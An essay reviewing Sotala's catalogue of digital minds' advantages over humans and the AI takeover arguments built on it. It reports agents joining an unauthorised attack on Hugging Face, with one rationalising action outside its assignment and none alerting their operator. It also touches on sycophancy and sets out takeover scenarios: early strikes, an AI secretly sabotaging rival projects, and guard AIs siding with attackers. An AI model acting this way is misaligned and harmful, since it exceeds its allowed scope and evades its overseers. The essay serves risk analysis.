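Most agents still communicate in text. The Fermat team used notes in a database, and the agents in the July incident used short messages and shared files. Running the same model didn't help them recognize each other. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. A model can read text much faster than a person, but the text contains only what the sender thought to include.

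### Transfer of skills

Sotala argues that if skills come in separable modules, one mind could master a skill and pass it on to all the others. In the extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, a population might rely on a few shared modules for almost everything and learn very little individually.

Today's AI has several partial versions of this skill transfer. Copying a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, transfers all of its skills at once. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task, is closer to a skill module, but it normally works only with the model it was made for. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, works between different models but requires more training and may lose some of the skill. Written instructions take the fewest resources to share, and any capable model can read them, but it must also be able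 to follow them.

Written know-how can spread quickly. During the July incident, one agent set up a personal inbox on the crowded message board, and about seven minutes later another had inspected it and copied the idea. Similarly, the November Fermat team inherited 47 lemmas that it could use without proving them again. People also learn from instructions and earlier results, so the main advantage here is speed. Copying weights, however, has no human equivalent, because no person can install another's training.

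### Human reasoning errors

Sotala's last category covers three kinds of human error. The first comes from mental shortcuts. People asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, and overlook reasons the growth might stop. More intelligent people are less prone to some biases, including overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that the brain's limited computing power causes part of the problem. A digital mind could rewrite its shortcuts or use more computing power, and an AGI might never have had the biases.

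Sotala was imagining an AGI whose designers had chosen how it reasoned. Language models learned from human writing, and they make some recognizably human mistakes. The groups that settled on an answer before hearing all the evidence failed much as human groups do in similar experiments. Greater ability helps models, as it helps people. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

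One weakness of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When a group of agents could build anything they liked, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Peer review works partly because reviewers miss different errors, but a thousand copies checking each other's work may all miss the same one.

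Another kind of error is socially motivated thinking. People may have evolved to hold beliefs that win allies, whether or not they are true, and to invent good reasons for conclusions they reached emotionally. A mind without this tendency could be far better at finding correct theories. It isn't clear that language models lack it. Developers train them partly on human ratings, which can reward sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Some agents' recorded reasoning also looks much like rationalization. In the programming-language dispute, one agent proposed a performance contest that its own language would probably win, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". One of the July agents recognized that the attack was outside its assignment, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

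The remaining error is to treat every other mind as if it were human. People do this with God and with AI, even when explicitly told not to. The records of the July incident make this error very tempting, because agents wrote about "sacrifice" and "permadeath". Those words come from human writing and don't show that ending a run early means to an agent what death means to a person.

Sotala thought an AGI might have the same difficulty with humans, since it might start without a good model of human behavior. Language models start with an enormous amount of human writing, so they are much better placed than he expected. They still misjudge people. The fantasy games had interfaces that players couldn't understand, and the agents Paliskara and colleagues studied sometimes made unsupported claims about other people. Models also misjudge each other. In the programming-language dispute, copies of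 the same model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

Sotala expected both sides to improve over time, but he warned that people could fall behind if digital minds changed faster than anyone could learn to predict them. Developers now replace their models every few months, and the replacements can behave very differently. Someone who had learned how agents handle a conflict from Opus 4.6 would have been wrong about how Mythos 5 handles one.

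## From a list of advantages to arguments about takeover

Sotala's 2012 paper doesn't explain how an AI would take power. Other writers soon used its list of advantages to do so, and Sotala later developed several accounts of his own.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) cites Sotala for advantages that may make AIs more intelligent than all of biological humanity, not just any one person. Faster thinking in a single mind isn't enough to support that claim. The claim also depends on the co-operative advantages, which require the mind to exist in many copies that work together better than people do.

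### Danaher's doomsday argument

John Danaher went further in his 2013 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He drew from the paper what he calls the Decisive Advantage Thesis, which holds that future AIs will have decisive advantages over humans. Sotala never states this thesis. Danaher shows why it matters with a four-step argument:

1. If something vastly more powerful than us has goals that undermine ours, doom is likely to follow.
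2. Any smarter-than-human AI we create is likely to be vastly more powerful than us.
3. Any such AI is likely to have goals that undermine ours.
4. So if we create such an AI, doom is likely to follow.

The catalogue supports the premise about power but not the premise about goals, which needs separate support. Danaher points out that an AI with hostile goals would be no great worry if it were no more capable than a person, since we already live with hostile people.

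The word "likely" is also a problem. Suppose a smarter-than-human AI has a 70% chance of being vastly more powerful than us and a 70% chance of having goals that conflict with ours, and that doom follows in 70% of the cases where both are true. If power and goals are independent, the argument implies about a 34% chance of doom, which would be an appalling risk but not a "likely" outcome.

Danaher also connects the thesis to the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on. Danaher thinks the catalogue makes a reasonably strong case for decisive advantages, but that either conclusion needs further argument, because the advantages must also be "of the right kind".

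One problem is that "decisive" means different things in the two arguments. An intelligence explosion requires AI to be better than people at designing AI, while a takeover requires it to have more power than humanity. A model could outdo every human researcher at designing its successor while running on machines that its owners can switch off. Another AI might be able to seize power through hacking or manipulation without being able to improve itself.

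### Bostrom's list

The usual term for the superiority needed for a takeover is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) also lists ten advantages of digital minds, and the list overlaps heavily with Sotala's. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's list.

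| Subject | Bostrom (2014) | Sotala (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | Speed of computational elements | Serial power |
| Size and memory | Number of elements; storage capacity | Parallel power and memory |
| Signals within a mind | Internal communication speed | No entry |
| Durability and senses | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | No entry |
| Ease of change | Editability | A condition for other advantages |
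| New faculties | New modules, modalities and algorithms | New mental modules; better algorithms |
| Motivation | Only freedom from fatigue | Modifiable motivation |
| Copies | Duplicability | Copyability |
| Shared goals | Goal coordination | Perfect co-operation |
| Shared learning | Memory sharing | Transfer of skills |
| Communication between minds | No entry | Superior communication |
| Human reasoning errors | No entry | Three entries |

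The overlap doesn't show that Bostrom borrowed from Sotala, who had himself taken several ideas from Bostrom's earlier work.

Bostrom's entry on internal communication adds a point missing from Sotala's list, that faster signals allow a mind to be physically larger. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 meters a second, or 1.2 meters in ten milliseconds. If two parts of a brain have to exchange a message and a reply in that time, they can't be more than 60 centimeters apart. Signals at the speed of light would allow about 1,500 kilometers. A single digital mind could therefore fill a data center, or in principle something far larger, and still react quickly.

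Bostrom is more careful than Sotala about transferring skills. He notes that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in a standard format, which the first uploads would not do. But like Sotala's list, his is limited because it mostly compares machines with individual brains. He makes his case for takeover separately, later in the book.

### Several routes to power

Sotala returned to the question with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in a survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a 2016 blog post by Sotala, used the survey to answer a common criticism that AI takeover stories depend on every event in a long chain happening. Sotala argues that an AI could gain a decisive advantage in several ways, and that blocking one leaves the others open.

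Three of his routes are sudden: a hardware overhang, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. Any of them could set off another. In the fourth, people hand over power gradually. Employers automate a job when a machine does it more cheaply or better. The remaining jobs, which need flexibility, make up a growing share of the economy, so the reward for building more flexible AI keeps rising. Eventually AI systems run large parts of society, and they might not stay obedient.

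If each of the four routes had an independent 20% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would succeed. But the sudden routes aren't independent. If AI progress gets harder faster than AI can speed it up, the intelligence explosion fails, and the speed explosion probably does too. Even if a route succeeds, a takeover also requires the AI to have harmful goals and enough freedom to pursue them. The gradual route adds the most to the case because it works even if every kind of explosion is impossible.

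### How far ahead could an AI see?

To take over, an AI would have to predict what people will do. Some critics doubt that greater intelligence would help much with this, because in a chaotic world, looking a little further ahead can require exponentially more measurements and computing. Weather forecasts, for example, get worse with each extra day because small errors in the starting data grow.

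In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala accepts that these limits are real but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. The size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs both restrict human intelligence, but neither determines when more intelligence stops being useful. He also cites a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people. Among participants in the top 1% of ability, 3% of the highest quarter later got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small edge over rivals can be enough to win tenure, so the figures don't measure how much better the most able people are at predicting the world.

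The paper's discussion of expertise is more useful for thinking about takeover. People become experts by practicing with good feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau found that weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and people who select staff perform badly. The second group rarely gets quick, clear feedback. Much of what an AI would need to do for a takeover, such as judging rivals and anticipating governments, is the kind of work human experts do badly.

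Sotala replies that better tools can make a field more predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. By 2015, software could judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly better than their friends could. An AI could also test its predictions against the huge online record of human behavior, much as chess players learn by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then looking it up. Still, an AI can't look up how a government would respond to a takeover attempt that nobody has made. Sotala concludes only that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant real-world abilities in a fairly short time.

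### Harm without world domination

An AI could do terrible damage without being able to rule the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a post summarizing a longer book chapter, Sotala therefore introduces the concept of a "major strategic advantage", a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophe as serious harm to well-being worldwide, with ten million or more deaths.

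Sotala argues that competition could push even a clever AI to attempt a takeover early, instead of hiding its intentions until it was sure of winning. In one hypothetical case, an AI has a 10% chance of succeeding today and would have a 50% chance after a year of preparation. If there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will move first and shut it out during that year, waiting gives it only a 5% chance overall. It does better by acting now, even though it will probably fail, and a failed attempt could still kill millions of people.

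An AI might also be dangerous without being superintelligent. Sotala uses the term "crucial capabilities" for the abilities that matter most for causing harm, and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI with enough skill in one of them could be a major threat while being worse than people at many other things. The skill it needs depends on the defenses it faces. Human-level ability is enough in some positions, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

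AI agents have already used one of these abilities against a real target. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, though they were far from superintelligent and interfered with one another.

The attack supports Sotala's idea that an AI can develop a dangerous ability well before it becomes superintelligent. It doesn't show that an AI has a major strategic advantage, because attacking one company falls far short of killing ten million people. But copying could make the danger grow quickly. An AI that was good at hacking could run as many copies of itself as its hardware allowed, so a shortage of skilled hackers would no longer limit the number of attacks.

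### Sotala's doubts about language models

Sotala has been skeptical that language models will lead to AGI without further discoveries. His *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) collects simple tasks that the models of the time got wrong. In one, he asked several models to rearrange six tiles on a three-by-three grid in as few moves as possible. They moved tiles diagonally, which the rules forbade, or lost track of them. GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves, but the correct answer is 15. The distances between the tiles' starting and final squares add up to 15, so no solution can be shorter, and a solver found one of that length.

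Claude solved the puzzle when Sotala first asked how one might approach such problems in general. It named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran the code. So it had the knowledge but didn't apply it without a hint. In a story Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet but later touched an item still in its pocket. Sotala suspected that models fit each problem to a familiar template instead of looking at the problem itself. An AGI would have to notice when a situation was new.

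He also wrote that future models passing all his examples would provide "zero evidence" that they could reach AGI. Developers could easily train a model on the examples, and its success would then be no evidence of how it handled anything new. He said he would change his mind if larger models once again got better at generalizing at the rate they used to.

He was initially about 70% sure that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, wouldn't change the overall picture. He lowered this to 30% at most after a commenter on the post argued that longer reasoning might fix these failures. Other commenters reported that newer models had solved the tile puzzle, usually by writing a search program.

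Expert opinion also changed. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Sotala's post had also predicted that models would keep improving on mathematics and programming tests without producing many novel results. That prediction has failed for mathematics, where AI has since solved famous problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

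Sotala's broader doubt about generalization is harder to settle. Mathematics has clear goals and checkable answers, and METR warned that the acceleration it measured at Anthropic might not extend to less well-defined work. Taking over a country is a very poorly defined task, but hacking is much more like mathematics because an attacker quickly finds out whether an attack has worked. If Sotala is right, AI may become dangerous in a few areas long before it can plan a takeover, as one would expect from his idea of crucial capabilities.

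### Could one AI outrun everyone else?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that a single AI project is very unlikely to overtake the rest of the world. In his view, progress usually comes from many modest innovations by many teams, who copy and buy one another's advances, so a project improving itself alone would be competing with the whole economy. AIs' ability to copy themselves weakens this argument somewhat, because a project with a small lead and enough hardware could quickly create a huge workforce. Hanson's objection is still a good one against a lone AI seizing the world, but it has less force against Sotala's later scenarios, several of which involve many AIs.

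A related view is that intelligence is largely collective. People achieve so much because they inherit knowledge and tools and divide up their work, so an AI as clever as one person would be far less capable than a civilization and would do better to trade with people than to fight them. Sotala's answer in the book chapter is a "collective takeoff". AIs that think and communicate much faster than people might gain more from trading with each other than with humans, and their shared economy could then outgrow ours even if no single AI was especially powerful. Today's agents have no such economy and mostly work for people. As the fantasy games showed, large teams of them can also still do badly when a task doesn't divide neatly.

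Joscha Bach objected that corporations and governments are already superhuman agents, and that AGI would only strengthen them. Sotala's 2012 reply listed things that organizations can't do, such as making their members think faster. One of Sotala's later scenarios comes closer to accepting Bach's point. In it, Google starts taking advice from a strategy AI, which makes the company more powerful. The advice grows more questionable, but by then society can't stop the company, and code written by the AI secretly sabotages competing AI projects. The AI never needs to escape, because the organization carries out its plans. Bach may be right that AGI would strengthen organizations, but people could still lose control of them.

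The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the argument from self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling chip density on schedule eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up everything else, and large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in ability. The usual reply is that AI can supply the extra researchers, since each improvement lets us run more or better ones. Forethought tried to estimate the balance that determines whether this is enough, and its range includes both acceleration and slowdown. Thorstad's argument is a serious problem for the intelligence explosion, but not for a gradual handover of power or an AI with one very dangerous skill.

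### What the catalogue leaves out

Sotala never listed the disadvantages of digital minds, but the first would probably be their dependence on people, who run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centers. An AI that crippled the economy before machines could do this work might soon cause its own shutdown. This gives an AI a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. This protection for people also weakens as automation spreads. In his 2016 post, Sotala suggested that much of hardware manufacturing might already be automated by the time general AI arrives.

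The catalogue also compares AI with people who have no AI. But governments and companies would have AI systems to find software flaws, watch for intruders and check other models' work. An AI that could easily defeat unaided humans might lose to humans with slightly weaker AI and far more hardware.

Much depends on whether the defending AIs would side with us. None of the agents in the July 2026 incident alerted OpenAI. If the AI guarding a network is a copy of the one attacking it, the network's owners can't assume it will side with them.
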